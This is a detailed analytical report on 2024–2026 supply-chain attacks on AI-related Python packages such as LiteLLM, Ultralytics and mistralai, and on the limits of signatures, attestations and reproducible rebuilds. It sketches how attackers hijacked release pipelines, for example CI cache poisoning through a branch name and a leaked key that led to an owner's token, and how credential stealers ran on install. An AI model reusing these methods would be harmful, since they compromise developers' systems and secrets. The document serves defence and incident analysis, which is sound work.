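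A second developer replied to Fibonar on Hacker News that he had found the malware at about the same time and in the same way. According to InfoQ (2026), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy thought the malware would have gone unnoticed for much longer without the mistake.

The attackers tried to slow the spread of the news. Snyk counted 88 comments posted on the public GitHub report by 73 hijacked accounts within 102 seconds. The attackers then used a maintainer's account to close the report.

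### How long the LiteLLM releases were online

Published figures range from 40 minutes to three hours:

| Account | End of exposure (UTC) | Time since 10:39 |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | About 11:19 | About 40 minutes |
| FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* (2026) | 11:25 | 46 minutes |
| PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) | About 13:11 | 2 hours 32 minutes |
| Snyk | About 13:38 | About 3 hours |

PyPI's figure is the best one because its staff quarantined the packages, which stopped downloads, and they have the server records. They received the first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload and took another 1 hour and 12 minutes to act on it. Counting from 10:39, the first report came at 11:58, the minute McMahon emailed them.

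McMahon's log also rules out both short figures, because he could still download the malware at 11:58. FutureSearch published its 46-minute figure a day later without resolving the conflict with its own engineer's log. LiteLLM has not explained its 40-minute figure, though it sensibly told users to check everything they had installed until 16:00. Snyk's end time is 27 minutes later than PyPI's.

The apparent size of the attack depends on the period measured. FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes, while PyPI counted more than 119,000 over the full period. PyPI's count averages about 780 a minute, compared with LiteLLM's usual 1,700 or so. PyPI concluded that 40 to 50 per cent of LiteLLM installations take whatever version is newest.

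Many of those users had installed LiteLLM only as a dependency of another package. FutureSearch found 2,337 PyPI packages that depend on it, 88 per cent of which would have allowed the malicious versions. A lock file protects only the people who install from it, so a library's lock file doesn't protect the library's users. Installing with `--require-hashes` and a hash list made before the attack would have blocked both files, although Snyk wrote that the option would have let the malware through.

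After the attack, LiteLLM moved publishing into an isolated environment and adopted PyPI's Trusted Publishing. It also compared 20 earlier PyPI releases with the matching commits on GitHub and found no discrepancies. LiteLLM's wheels contain readable Python, so an outsider could have made the same comparison for version 1.82.8 and seen the extra file. Checking vLLM's compiled extensions this way requires rebuilding them from source.

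Three days later, malicious versions of Telnyx, a library for telephone services, appeared on PyPI and stayed online for 3 hours and 42 minutes. PyPI traced them to the same Trivy compromise.

### Lightning, mistralai and agent-framework

Attackers used the real names of three more AI packages later in 2026:

| | lightning | mistralai | agent-framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Training AI models | Using Mistral's models from Python | Microsoft's toolkit for building AI agents |
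| Malicious versions | 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 | 2.4.6 | 1.26.1 and 1.26.2 |
| Date | 30 April | 12 May | 17 November |
| Time online | No figure from the maintainers | About three to four hours | About 45 minutes |
| Way in | Not established | A worm that involved a developer's device | Not established |
| Malware in the public source | Probably not | No | No |

Mistral, a French AI company, is the only one of the three publishers that has explained how its attacker got in. According to Mistral (2026), the cause was a worm, a self-spreading program, from compromised TanStack packages for web developers. It reached a developer's device but not the company's wider infrastructure. When imported on Linux, the malicious Python package downloaded a second program in the background. Mistral described that program as a credential thief, but the project's own advisory, in the copy by Positive Technologies'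 *PT-2026-44736 · Pypi · Mistralai* (2026), calls its behaviour unknown because nobody had analysed it for the advisory. The same worm published malicious JavaScript versions of Mistral's library, which didn't work because they referred to a missing file.

Trusted Publishing offers little protection while another credential still allows uploads. The mistralai project already used it, but the attacker's upload bypassed it, according to GitLab's *GHSA-wx9m-wx4f-4cmg* (2026). The repository had no tag, commit or release run for version 2.4.6. Mistral has not identified the credential its attacker used. This case also weakens FutureSearch's argument that Trusted Publishing would have prevented the LiteLLM attack.

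The best evidence of how the attacker published the malicious Lightning versions is circumstantial. The maintainers were still investigating at their last update on 12 May, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026). *Anatomy of the Lightning PyPI compromise*, by the security company Safety, reports that whoever uploaded the malicious versions used Python 3.14.3, while the genuine release came from Python 3.9.25. The project also normally publishes three related packages within seconds of each other, but this time only one appeared. Safety infers that the attacker had valid credentials and worked outside the release pipeline, but acknowledges that the evidence does not show how they got the credentials.

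Reports disagree about which of Lightning's two package names, `lightning` or `pytorch-lightning`, the attacker used. Safety found malicious versions only of `lightning`, but the advisory database lists `pytorch-lightning`. Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* (2026) uses both names for the same releases, which appeared 13 minutes apart. Someone who searched their machines only for `pytorch-lightning` could have missed the infection.

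The agent-framework attack also used start-up files, but it did not cause runaway processes as the LiteLLM attack had. *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026) lists several signs that the releases came from outside Microsoft's normal process. The main branch contained no malicious code, and version 1.26.1 had no tag. Microsoft usually publishes a wheel, a source distribution and a matching core package together, but this release was a single wheel that relied on the previous core version. Applications therefore kept working normally. The malware targeted credentials for Microsoft's Azure cloud and for automated build services, as *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* (Kovacs, 2026) also reported.

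The attacker uploaded the second version after the first was removed, according to KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026). Deleting the malicious file evidently did not remove the attacker's ability to publish, and by 22 November Microsoft had not explained how the attacker had obtained it. The article also reports a warning from the security company JFrog that uninstalling the package with pip starts Python, which runs the malware again.

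PyPI recommends that users wait a few days before installing new releases. A three-day delay would have kept out the malicious versions of LiteLLM, mistralai and agent-framework, which were all removed within four hours. It would not have protected everyone from torchtriton, which people were still installing five days after the first infections. The delay also depends on other people installing new releases early enough to find malware. McMahon found the LiteLLM malware because his editor had installed the newest release immediately.

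### Lookalike names

An attacker without stolen credentials can register a new package name and wait for people to install it by mistake. The name may be a misspelling of a popular package or sound like an official addition. PyPI calls this the usual form of malware on its servers, where 700 to 800 new projects appear every day.

Attacks through confused package names work well against inference engines. PyPI gives an unused name to whoever registers it first, so a stranger could publish a package called `vllm-plugins` that a user might reasonably assume came from the vLLM project. Once she installs it, vLLM's plugin system can run its code. A valid signature would only identify the stranger's repository, so she needs to take the exact package name from the engine's own documentation.

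### The limits of incident reports

Download figures are poor estimates of the number of victims. A participant in the forum thread *liteLLM compromised?* pointed out that mirrors copy every new PyPI package automatically, sometimes more than once. FutureSearch counted each of the 23,142 pip downloads of LiteLLM 1.82.8 as an infected environment, though some may never have led to a running program. The figures can also be too low, since a company may download a package once, build it into a container image, and start that image on hundreds of servers.

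The agent-framework case has a rare second measurement, the number of messages the attacker captured. The package has about 190,000 downloads a month, which averages to around 200 in 45 minutes. The attacker collected the stolen data through a free web service that stores a limited number of messages, and Read confirmed that the service had captured at most 50. Even fewer machines may have sent them, since one machine could send several messages. But a single message from a build server could contain the credentials for publishing another package.

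Companies that sell protection against these attacks wrote many of the reports. Socket's *Microsoft’s agent-framework PyPI package Compromised with Credential Stealer* (2026) appears under a banner with its sales team's phone number. Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* invites readers to open an account. Such companies benefit when an attack looks large and their detection looks fast. One such claim, that Socket's scanner flagged Lightning within 18 minutes, comes second-hand from Borecraft (2026). The companies' technical findings are still valuable and often irreplaceable, because PyPI removes malicious files quickly and outsiders may then depend on whichever company saved a copy or recorded the upload. The affected projects have interests too, and LiteLLM's figure of 40 minutes made its exposure look much shorter than it was.

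The largest gap in this evidence is attacks that nobody has noticed. A crash exposed the LiteLLM malware and a half-second delay exposed the XZ backdoor, so more careful programming might have kept both hidden. The known cases are therefore a poor guide to how common such attacks are. They also overrepresent malware that steals credentials, which has to contact an outside server and so leaves traces on the network. None of these reports describes a package that altered a model's answers. Code that did so for a few chosen prompts could work without sending any data out, and the methods used in these investigations would not reliably have found it.

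## Attacks carried by a project's own source or release pipeline

In the March 2026 attack on LiteLLM, the attackers uploaded their files straight to PyPI, so GitHub had no tag for either malicious version. When attackers instead get code into a project's source, or into what its release pipeline builds, no tag is missing, and the malicious file comes from the expected workflow, often with a valid signature. This happened to Ultralytics in 2024 and to LiteLLM in October 2026. Xinference, an inference platform, may be a third case.

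### Ultralytics, December 2024

Ultralytics publishes a Python library for YOLO, a widely used family of models that find objects in images. On 4 December 2024 its release pipeline published version 8.3.41, which downloaded and ran a cryptocurrency miner on users' machines. The attacker didn't need permission to change the project's code, because the attack went through the automation around it:

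1. Ultralytics had a workflow that tidied the formatting of changes proposed by outsiders. It ran with the main repository's permissions, not the outsider's.
2. The workflow inserted the name of the proposed change's branch into a shell command. The attacker proposed a change from a branch whose name was itself a command, and the build machine executed it.
3. This gave the attacker a way to put altered files into the project's build cache.
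4. When the project next published a release, the publishing workflow restored the cache, and the malicious code ended up in the package.

Nobody had to approve or merge the proposed change, and the public source stayed clean. The maintainers published 8.3.42 the next day as a replacement, but it contained the miner too. On 7 December the attacker uploaded two more malicious versions, 8.3.45 and 8.3.46, directly to PyPI, using an old token that the project had not revoked when it moved to Trusted Publishing.

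PyPI's attestations helped investigators tell the two routes apart. Versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 had valid attestations from Ultralytics' own publishing workflow, so the investigators knew to look for the fault inside the pipeline. The two later versions had no attestations, which pointed to a stolen upload credential.

Checking the attestations would not have exposed the miner, because they correctly identified the workflow and the commit on which it ran. The altered files came from the cache, which a publish attestation doesn't describe. SLSA Level 3 forbids this kind of influence between builds. An outsider who rebuilt Ultralytics from the public source with an empty cache would have obtained a clean package.

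### Xinference, April 2026

Xinference serves models through engines such as vLLM and llama.cpp, so malicious code in it can access prompts and answers without changing the engine. Versions 2.6.0 to 2.6.2, from April 2026, contained malicious code. Some reports say the attacker committed the payload to the project's public repository, but I treat this as unconfirmed.

If the payload was in the repository, a rebuild would have reproduced it, and the match would have made the release look more trustworthy. If the attacker added it during the build or upload, the rebuilt copy would have lacked it. The run of three affected versions fits both explanations, because a payload in the source carries over into each release until somebody deletes it, and an attacker with a stolen upload credential can upload three times.

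To settle such a question, an investigator has to find the payload in the commit from which the project built the release. Finding it somewhere else in the repository isn't enough, because somebody could have added it afterwards. The hosting service's record of when each commit arrived is better evidence of timing than the dates in Git, which the person making the commit can set freely. The payload's absence today proves little, because a maintainer may have overwritten the history while cleaning up.

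### LiteLLM 1.107.0: from a leaked key to an owner's token

On 21 October 2026, seven months after the March attack, LiteLLM's official pipeline built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026), written by LiteLLM's head of security and one of its engineers, traces the attack to a mistake in May.

On 27 May somebody committed a configuration file to one of the company's public repositories. The file contained the master key to an installation of the LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental system in which AI agents propose code changes on GitHub. The team soon noticed, overwrote the commit, and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but it never revoked the master key. Overwriting a commit doesn't help against anyone who has already copied it, and the old version often remains reachable by its identifier.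 Jensen and Wang link to the overwritten commit.

The key worked for another 136 days. On 10 October the attacker used it to enter the agent platform and found a GitHub access token there. The token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's whole GitHub organisation. The platform needed a token to propose changes, but it could have used one from a separate account with few permissions. GitHub normally requires owners to confirm their identity again before sensitive changes, but not when the changes are made with this type of token, because the owner already passed that check when creating it.

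The attacker now had full control of every LiteLLM repository. They added commits to branches of internal repositories, which started workflows that collected the secrets stored for automated builds. This gave the attacker two engineers' tokens and access to other internal systems, where they mostly looked for keys to AI providers. *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain* (Zanki, 2026), a source outside the company, supports the date of 10 October, eleven days before the release.

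The maintainers at first said that the token had come from the logs of an internal installation that was open to the internet, according to Park (2026) in *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격*, a post on the Korean PyTorch forum. Jensen and Wang replaced this account in their article on 23 October and warn that some of the earlier updates were wrong. Articles from the first two days may still contain the old version.

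### How the official pipeline built the attacker's code

LiteLLM keeps its release workflow in a separate repository, the project releaser. The workflow fetches the LiteLLM source, builds the packages and publishes them. The attacker wanted it to fetch a malicious copy of the source from another repository.

They first proposed the change in the ordinary way but couldn't get the required approval, because the releaser had strict rules about who could approve changes. They then used the owner's token to turn off the restrictions and pushed the change directly. Jensen and Wang call this the noisier approach because it leaves conspicuous entries in GitHub's audit log. Evidently nobody acted on those entries before the release went out.

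A release also needed its own approval. Normally, an engineer started the release and a special account that worked only from a physical device in LiteLLM's office approved it. Earlier that week, the team had relaxed this rule to publish fixes more often, so one engineer could start a release and any other engineer could approve it. The attacker had two engineers' tokens and used one for each step.

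Jensen and Wang point out that the owner's token would have let the attacker relax or remove the rule anyway, so the temporary relaxation only made the attack harder to notice. On the day of the attack, LiteLLM wrote that the attacker had to defeat "multiple independent security controls", but the controls weren't independent, because one token could disable all of them. Several builders that share a base image have the same weakness.

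The files reached PyPI at 11:39 UTC. LiteLLM learned of them shortly before 13:00 and began removing them. Park lists the periods for each place:

| Where | What was malicious | Removed (UTC) | Time online |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyPI | All seven wheels | 13:23 | 1 hour 43 minutes |
| GitHub's container registry | Three images, each under four tags | 13:51 | 2 hours 4 minutes |
| Docker Hub | One image under four tags | 14:20 | 2 hours 33 minutes |

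Docker Hub took longest because the team had to wake the people with access to it. Three of the four tags were `latest`, `main-latest` and `main-stable`, which move to each new release. An operator who used one of them could get the malicious image just by restarting a server, while one who had recorded the digest would have kept the old image. Park also cites Wiz's estimate of about 49,000 downloads of the PyPI release, but warns that this includes mirrors and automated builds.

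### What the release installed

*Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026), an analysis for the security company SafeDep, describes three files added to the package. A 12-byte start-up file, `cook.pth`, loaded `cook.py`, which stole credentials. The third file, `sitecustomize.py`, has a name that Python also looks for whenever it starts. It launched a background program that looked up a server address on GitHub every hour, ran the credential stealer again, and downloaded and executed any code supplied by that server.

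The malware also read the environment variables of every process it had permission to inspect, so it could steal secrets such as a Hugging Face token from an engine on the same machine, even if the engine's own Python environment was clean. On a LiteLLM gateway, it searched the database for the stored keys of every connected AI provider. It sent the encrypted results to `litellm.dev`, a domain the attacker had registered eight days before the release. The company's real domain is `litellm.ai`.

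Besides stealing keys, the backdoor could have copied prompts or changed answers on an affected gateway, because it ran whatever code the attacker chose. None of the accounts reports that it did either.

### How SafeDep compared the release with the repository

SafeDep found the point of entry by comparing LiteLLM's source distribution with the public Git history. Git makes this fairly easy because it identifies each file's contents by a hash. The hash covers a short header with the file's length, followed by the contents, so two identical files have the same identifier whatever their names or dates. Anyone can compute the identifier of a file from a release and look for it in a commit:

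```
git hash-object --no-filters FILE
git ls-tree -r COMMIT
```

The first command prints the identifier of one file from the unpacked archive. Run inside a copy of the repository, the second lists the identifiers of all files in a commit. Singh's comparison went as follows:

1. The tag `v1.107.0` led to a commit from 06:59 UTC. But the configuration file in that commit gave the version as 1.108.0, so the tag did not mark the source of the release.
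2. SafeDep compared every file in the source distribution with other commits. The best match was a commit on the main branch from 08:50 UTC.
3. Five files still differed from that commit. Four were configuration files for Rust code, each with an extra line that pointed to the project's README.
4. The genuine releases 1.106.2 and 1.107.0rc2 had the same extra lines, so these were a normal product of LiteLLM's release process.
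5. The fifth file was `pyproject.toml`, which controls how the Python package is built. It contained a new line, `data = "cook"`.

LiteLLM uses maturin, a build tool for Python packages that contain Rust code. The added setting made maturin copy everything in a folder called `cook` into a part of the wheel that pip installs directly into site-packages. No public commit of LiteLLM contains the setting or the folder.

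In the source distribution, only this line revealed the attack, because the attacker's build had left out the `cook` folder. The wheels contained all three malicious files, and each wheel's own list of contents included them. A careful user therefore has to compare the source distribution with the repository, and the wheel with what that source should produce.

OSV's *MAL-2026-2144* (2026), a public database entry on the malicious LiteLLM versions, shows that such a release can confuse automated tools. Its main text describes the stealer and the backdoor in detail, but it also includes an assessment credited to the security scanner Amazon Inspector, which found no stolen credentials, backdoor or suspicious start-up files in version 1.107.0. The scanner may have examined the source distribution, which doesn't contain them, but the entry doesn't explain the contradiction.

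Step 4 matters because many projects alter files during a release, so a comparison nearly always finds differences. Without an earlier release to compare with, the four README lines would have looked as unfamiliar as the fifth change. The faulty tag made the task harder, because a user who trusted it would have had to sort through all the ordinary changes made in the two hours between the commits.

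A more careful attacker could have made the comparison much less useful. LiteLLM described the malware as compiled, but Singh found that `cook.py` was compressed and encoded Python code. The attacker could have put the payload in LiteLLM's Rust code instead. The wheel would then have contained a different binary but no extra files. If the attacker had also supplied a source distribution with the original Rust code, every readable file would have matched the repository, and an outsider would have had to recompile the Rust code to find the change.

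The comparison also could not show how the code got in. OSV concluded that somebody had injected it during the build or the upload, and outsiders could infer no more than that. Only the maintainers' records showed that the pipeline had fetched its source from the wrong repository.

### Which source an attestation would have named

LiteLLM 1.107.0 probably carried a PyPI attestation, but this is unconfirmed, and PyPI has removed the release. PyPI's *LiteLLM* page for an earlier version, 1.83.8, lists attestations for the wheel and the source distribution. According to PyPI's *Producing attestations*, the standard publishing workflow for GitHub creates them automatically. LiteLLM also stated that its pipeline "signed" the release, but this may refer only to the Docker images.

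The attestations for 1.83.8 identify the publisher as the workflow `publish-litellm.yml` in the repository `BerriAI/project-releaser`, rather than `BerriAI/litellm`, where the source code is. BerriAI is the company behind LiteLLM. This is by design, since PyPI uses the Trusted Publisher as the signing identity and LiteLLM publishes from `project-releaser`. The commit in the certificate would normally come from `project-releaser` too.

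If 1.107.0 had carried the same kind of attestation, it would also have correctly named `BerriAI/project-releaser`, because the attacker changed what the workflow fetched but the workflow still ran in that repository. A user who required files from that repository would have accepted the malware. A user who required `BerriAI/litellm`, which seems the more natural choice, would have rejected the malware along with every genuine release.

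LiteLLM had separated the two repositories to protect its publishing credentials. That is good practice, but it removed the link between a package's attestation and its source code. SLSA provenance could restore the link if the build service recorded which repository and commit the workflow had fetched. Users could then reject any package not built from LiteLLM's main branch. The build service would have to observe the download directly, because an attacker who controlled the workflow could make it report a false repository or commit.

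Users could also accept only known commits of the releaser. The attacker had to change the releaser, which would have given it a new commit identifier. But any honest change by the maintainers would also produce a new identifier, so users would have to review each change.

### LiteLLM's changes after March and October

After the March attack, LiteLLM rebuilt its release process. Dholakia, in *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM*, listed five changes. All were reasonable answers to what had gone wrong in March, when a compromised scanner read a long-lived PyPI token, but they gave little protection in October:

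| Change after March | What happened in October |
|---|---|
| Tests and security scans run in isolated environments | The attacker came in through a leaked key, not a scanner |
| A separate repository handles releases | The owner's token gave access to both repositories |
| Trusted Publishing replaces the long-lived PyPI token | The attacker ran the workflow that PyPI trusted |
| Nobody can change a Docker release tag after publication | `v1.107.0` was a new tag, and `latest` is supposed to move |
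| LiteLLM signs its Docker images | The pipeline signed the malicious images |

The changes gave some protection. The releaser's approval rules stopped the attacker's first attempt and forced them to use the owner's token openly. Trusted Publishing left no stored PyPI token to steal, so the attacker had to go through the pipeline. But none of the five changes limited what the owner's account could do.

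The response to the October attack went further in this respect. The company removed every member from its GitHub organisation except one account it was sure of, and began revoking every token for every internal system. These steps dealt directly with the stolen credentials. The company also replaced its image-signing key on 23 October, because the attacker had been able to read secrets from automated builds and the old key might no longer be private.

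When a project replaces a key, users have to decide whether to trust the new one. LiteLLM published its new key in a commit to its GitHub repository two days after an attacker had controlled that repository. At first, GitHub did not show the commit as verified. On 30 October, LiteLLM reported that GitHub now did, and added the key's fingerprint to its account of the incident.

On 15 November LiteLLM stopped using a stored key for new releases and moved to keyless signing. According to LiteLLM's *Docker Image Security Guide*, users should accept only signatures with this identity:

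```
BerriAI/project-releaser/.github/workflows/release.yml@refs/heads/main
```

Keyless signing prevents an attacker who breaks in briefly from copying a key and signing images months later. It would not have stopped the October release, though, because the signing identity belongs to what appears to be the same releaser repository that the attacker redirected. If someone again changed that repository's main branch and ran the release workflow, Sigstore would issue a valid certificate with the identity that users are told to expect.

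Requiring this exact identity instead of a looser pattern, as the guide advises, keeps out signatures from other branches and workflows. Operators who still run older images can also allow the key from October. The policy tool accepts an image if either check succeeds, so while the old key is allowed, an attacker with a copy of it could sign new images that pass. The guide rightly tells operators to remove the key once they have upgraded.

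LiteLLM has also announced that Trail of Bits examined its code for security flaws and that a private registry now gives organisations fixes for the most severe flaws before the public sees them. The examination should make the gateway safer but has little to do with how the company builds releases. Users have good reason to want early fixes, and the October attack did not affect LiteLLM's private enterprise releases. But until the company publishes the source of such a fix, outsiders have nothing to compare the private release with.

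A check that cannot be disabled from the owner's account would address the October failure more directly. For example, a separate organisation could fetch each release, compare it with the public main branch, and publish the result. This comparison would have found the added line and the three extra files without access to LiteLLM's systems. It would protect users only if it finished before they installed the release, so the organisation would have to complete it within minutes or ask users to wait.

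### Which checks would have caught each attack

The table below covers the three cases above and also torchtriton and the March attack on LiteLLM. Its entries are judgements about what each check would have done if users had applied it properly at the time. Few users did, and some of the checks didn't yet exist. An asterisk marks the three entries based on what investigators or the maintainers found in the actual release.

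| Attack | Pinned hash | Publisher signature | Attestation with source policy | Comparison with repository | Independent rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| torchtriton, December 2022 | Catches | Catches | Catches | Catches | Catches |
| Ultralytics 8.3.41 and 8.3.42, December 2024 | Catches | Misses | Misses* | Catches | Catches |
| Ultralytics 8.3.45 and 8.3.46, December 2024 | Catches | Unclear | Catches | Catches | Catches |
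| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, March 2026 | Catches | Unclear | Catches | Catches | Catches |
| Xinference 2.6.0 to 2.6.2, April 2026 | Catches | Unclear | Unclear | Depends on the source | Depends on the source |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0, October 2026 | Catches | Misses* | Probably misses | Catches* | Catches |

A list of pinned hashes made before each attack would have blocked every one of these files, because none of them was on it. It would not have helped anyone who wanted to upgrade, though, and in the torchtriton case people were installing nightly builds because they wanted that day's version.

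The **publisher signature** column assumes that the project signs its files with a key stored in its release pipeline and that users know the matching public key. The stranger who registered torchtriton on PyPI had no access to PyTorch's pipeline and could not have signed as PyTorch. For the first two Ultralytics versions, the project's own pipeline would have signed the altered package. LiteLLM's pipeline did sign in October. In March, attackers stole secrets from LiteLLM's build environment, and would probably have taken a signing key stored there. The attacker behind the later Ultralytics versions had obtained an upload token from the project's automation, and would probably have obtained a signing key stored there too. For Xinference, the result depends on whether the attacker used the project's pipeline or had access to its keys.

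**Attestation with source policy.** The user accepts a file only if its attestation names the expected repository and workflow. This policy would have accepted the first two Ultralytics versions, which had valid attestations, and rejected the later two, which had none. A fake torchtriton could not have carried PyTorch's identity, although PyPI had no attestations in 2022. The March entry also assumes that LiteLLM had already adopted Trusted Publishing, in which case the attackers' direct uploads would have lacked the right attestation. PyPI (2026) reports that LiteLLM adopted it only after the attack, so in March the policy would have rejected genuine releases as well. The October entry is marked "probably" because nobody has produced the attestation for 1.107.0, and because a provenance record that truthfully named the fetched repository could have caught the attack. The Xinference entry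 depends on how the attacker published the malicious versions.

Comparing the releases with their public repositories could have exposed the changes in three packages, all of which had readable Python code. The false torchtriton contained a program that was not in Triton's source, and the Ultralytics miner and LiteLLM's March malware were also missing from the public repositories. SafeDep's work confirms the October entry, though only after the attack had begun. If Xinference's payload was in the public repository, a comparison would not have revealed it, because the release and the source would have matched.

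The **Independent rebuild** column assumes that an outsider builds the affected package from its public source, with her own tools and an empty cache, and investigates every difference. She would have had to rebuild torchtriton itself, not just PyTorch. For Ultralytics, reusing the project's cache could have reproduced the miner. Her copy of LiteLLM 1.107.0 would have lacked the three added files, so she could have noticed them without an exact match, even if the compiled Rust parts had differed for harmless reasons. Building from the published source distribution would not have given her the malware either, because it lacked the folder that the added line refers to. A payload in Xinference's source would also have ended up in her build, and somebody would have had to find it by reading the code.

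## How much AI software and how many model files outsiders can rebuild

An independent rebuild would have exposed most of the attacks in the table above, if an outsider could have done one. Whether outsiders can rebuild software depends heavily on who publishes it. Nearly all of Debian's packages build reproducibly, but automated tools could exactly reproduce only about one in ten popular Python releases. Publishers of the quantized model files that llama.cpp users usually load rarely disclose everything needed to rebuild them.

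### Debian and Nix

Debian's test system builds each package twice under deliberately different conditions and compares the results. About 96.9 per cent of Debian 12 packages for ordinary PC processors came out identical, according to project statistics cited in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026). The test system makes both copies, so this figure doesn't measure how many packages match the binaries that users download.

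Malka and Engelen report that a 2025 study by Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann found more than 90 per cent of over 80,000 Nix packages to be reproducible. In *No Snake Oil*, Dietrich and White (2026) say the same study covered more than 700,000 packages, presumably because the study rebuilt many of them at several dates. They add that build dates written into the files caused a significant share of the failures.

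Malka and Engelen designed Lila to keep such results up to date without one organisation doing all the compiling. Nix can run a command after every local build. Lila uses this to record the hashes of the build recipe and the resulting files, sign the record with the builder's key, and send it to the server. The server can also import hashes from NixOS's official build service, so a volunteer's result can be compared with the official one. Volunteers can also build old versions, which helps maintainers see when a package stopped being reproducible. The 150,000 figure is a count of reports, not a success rate. Coverage depends on how much computing time people donate.

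### Python packages

Debian and Nix keep a record of how they built each package. PyPI only receives finished files, so an outsider first has to work out which commit a wheel came from, which tools built it and which commands the project ran. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) calls a package verifiable only if an outsider can recover all these details and then reproduce the file.

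Researchers wrote a program that automatically tries to rebuild packages and compare them with the published versions, and ran it on 34,005 packages from four registries, including 9,000 from PyPI. Half of the PyPI packages had attestations. Among the other half, the program rebuilt and compared 49.1 per cent, and 64.6 per cent of those matched, or about 32 per cent of that half. The program counted packages as matching even if they differed in archive details such as timestamps, or in a fixed list of metadata that doesn't run as code.

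The sample left out packages with no link to a public repository, which made up 14.7 to 42.4 per cent of packages, depending on the registry. The rate for PyPI as a whole is therefore probably lower, although a better program might have rebuilt more.

Solarin and colleagues successfully rebuilt a much larger share of PyPI packages with attestations than of the general sample, but the information in the attestations accounted for little of the difference. When they rebuilt the same attested packages with and without that information, it raised the success rate by only 3.6 percentage points. Even without it, the success rate was 39.9 points higher than for the general sample. Projects that publish attestations evidently tend to have tidier builds.

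The most common cause of a mismatch was a different version of a build tool or dependency. For example, the package tidesurf was built with version 3.2.3 of Cython, which translates Python-like code into C. The project hadn't specified an exact version, so the rebuild used 3.2.6 and produced different C files. In a trial with 210 JavaScript and Rust packages, rerunning the project's own release workflow improved the result for only five.

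Dietrich and White tested a stricter standard on popular Python packages. They used two tools, Oracle's macaron and Google's OSS Rebuild, to rebuild 10,449 releases that contained no compiled code. The percentages below are shares of all 10,449:

| Result | macaron | OSS Rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| The tool produced a wheel | 7,106 (68.0%) | 5,908 (56.5%) |
| The wheel was identical to PyPI's | 1,092 (10.5%) | 1,131 (10.8%) |
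| The Python source matched, and the wheels were equivalent apart from harmless differences | 3,588 (34.3%) | 4,374 (41.9%) |

The paper's headline rates for identical wheels, 15.4 and 19.1 per cent, are higher because they count only successful rebuilds.

For the last row, Dietrich and White wrote a program that ignores differences such as the name of a standard build tool, comments and line endings. It still compares hashes of all the other files, so it should detect an added start-up file like the ones in LiteLLM's malicious releases. People reviewed the rules for which differences are harmless, but no one has checked them by computer. Without such rules, a security team that investigated every mismatch would spend most of its time on false alarms.

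LiteLLM was among the failures. OSS Rebuild couldn't handle the build tool used for version 1.83.13, and macaron failed on a test version of 1.84.0 because it lacked the required release of another tool.

Google's OSS Rebuild service rebuilds popular packages and publishes attestations of the results. Solarin and colleagues compared it with their own program on 600 packages from three registries. OSS Rebuild verified 158 and their program verified 331. On PyPI, most of their program's lead came from packages that OSS Rebuild already covers, where it verified 66 of 100 and OSS Rebuild verified 26. Of 100 popular Python packages outside that coverage, the two tools verified 23 and 25, and neither could verify 71. The comparison comes from the developers of one of the tools, who acknowledge that they may have missed some of OSS Rebuild's settings.

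### How common attestations are

The share of PyPI software with attestations depends on whether one counts packages or uploads. When PyPI announced the feature in November 2024, 20 of the 360 most popular packages used it, according to the forum post *PyPI now supports digital attestations*. In 2025, 17 per cent of all uploads included an attestation, according to PyPI's annual review (PyPI, 2025).

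Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, found that 40 per cent of the PyPI packages he sampled had at least one attested release, but he included only packages with at least four releases in about two and a half years. Solarin and colleagues checked only the latest release of each package and found attestation rates between 2.0 and 6.6 per cent across their four registries. Busy projects upload more files and seem more likely to automate publishing, which probably explains much of the difference.

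Even where attestations exist, they are awkward to check automatically. Santos-Grueiro tested a rule that stores a package's full signing identity and warns when that identity changes. The rule produced warnings for 75.8 per cent of packages with at least two attested releases, largely because the certificate includes the Git branch or tag, which often changes with each release.

An attestation can also point a rebuilder to the wrong commit. For version 1.5.2 of the testing library freezegun, macaron followed the attestation to the commit that started the release workflow. The project updated its version number in a later commit, so macaron built version 1.5.1.

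### PyTorch, vLLM and llama.cpp

There appears to be no published reproducibility rate for PyTorch, vLLM or machine-learning packages as a group. Dietrich and White left out 1,731 releases with compiled components because neither of their tools builds them. PyTorch and vLLM both have such components. Solarin and colleagues included compiled packages, which on PyPI matched far less often than pure Python ones because the contents of a compiled package depend on the compiler, its settings and the platform.

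There is little evidence on individual packages. In September 2021, Guix developers confirmed that their PyTorch build was reproducible after they separated out NNPACK, a library of neural-network routines whose build still varied. Cascadian (2025) found that Debian's build of PyTorch's audio library wrote the name of the build directory into its files, and that one extra build option fixed this in local tests.

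Some tests were inconclusive. Debian's test system ran out of time while building PyTorch for 32-bit ARM processors in February 2024, according to Reproducible Builds' *pytorch* page. A December 2025 test of ggml, llama.cpp's arithmetic library, stopped with a "404" error, according to the project's *ggml* page. Debian's changelog for llama.cpp lists a patch for the reproducibility bug that Lamb reported. None of this evidence covers the official vLLM or PyTorch wheels with GPU code, which most servers run.

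### Quantized model files

The model file that a verified engine loads often comes from a third party. A developer typically releases weights in 16-bit precision. Someone else then quantizes them to about 4 bits each, so that the model fits on a laptop, and uploads the result to Hugging Face as a GGUF file. The developer's signature on the original weights doesn't cover this new file. The person who quantized it can sign it, but that signature doesn't prove that they made no other changes to the weights.

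Liu and Tsai therefore treat quantization as a kind of build. They write it as

*Q* = *T*(*W*, *θ*, *C*, *M*; *E*),

where *Q* is the quantized file, *T* is the quantization program, and the inputs are:

| Symbol | Input | In a GGUF file |
|---|---|---|
| *W* | Full-precision weights | Usually the publisher's own 16-bit GGUF file |
| *θ* | Recipe | The number format for each tensor (array of weights) |
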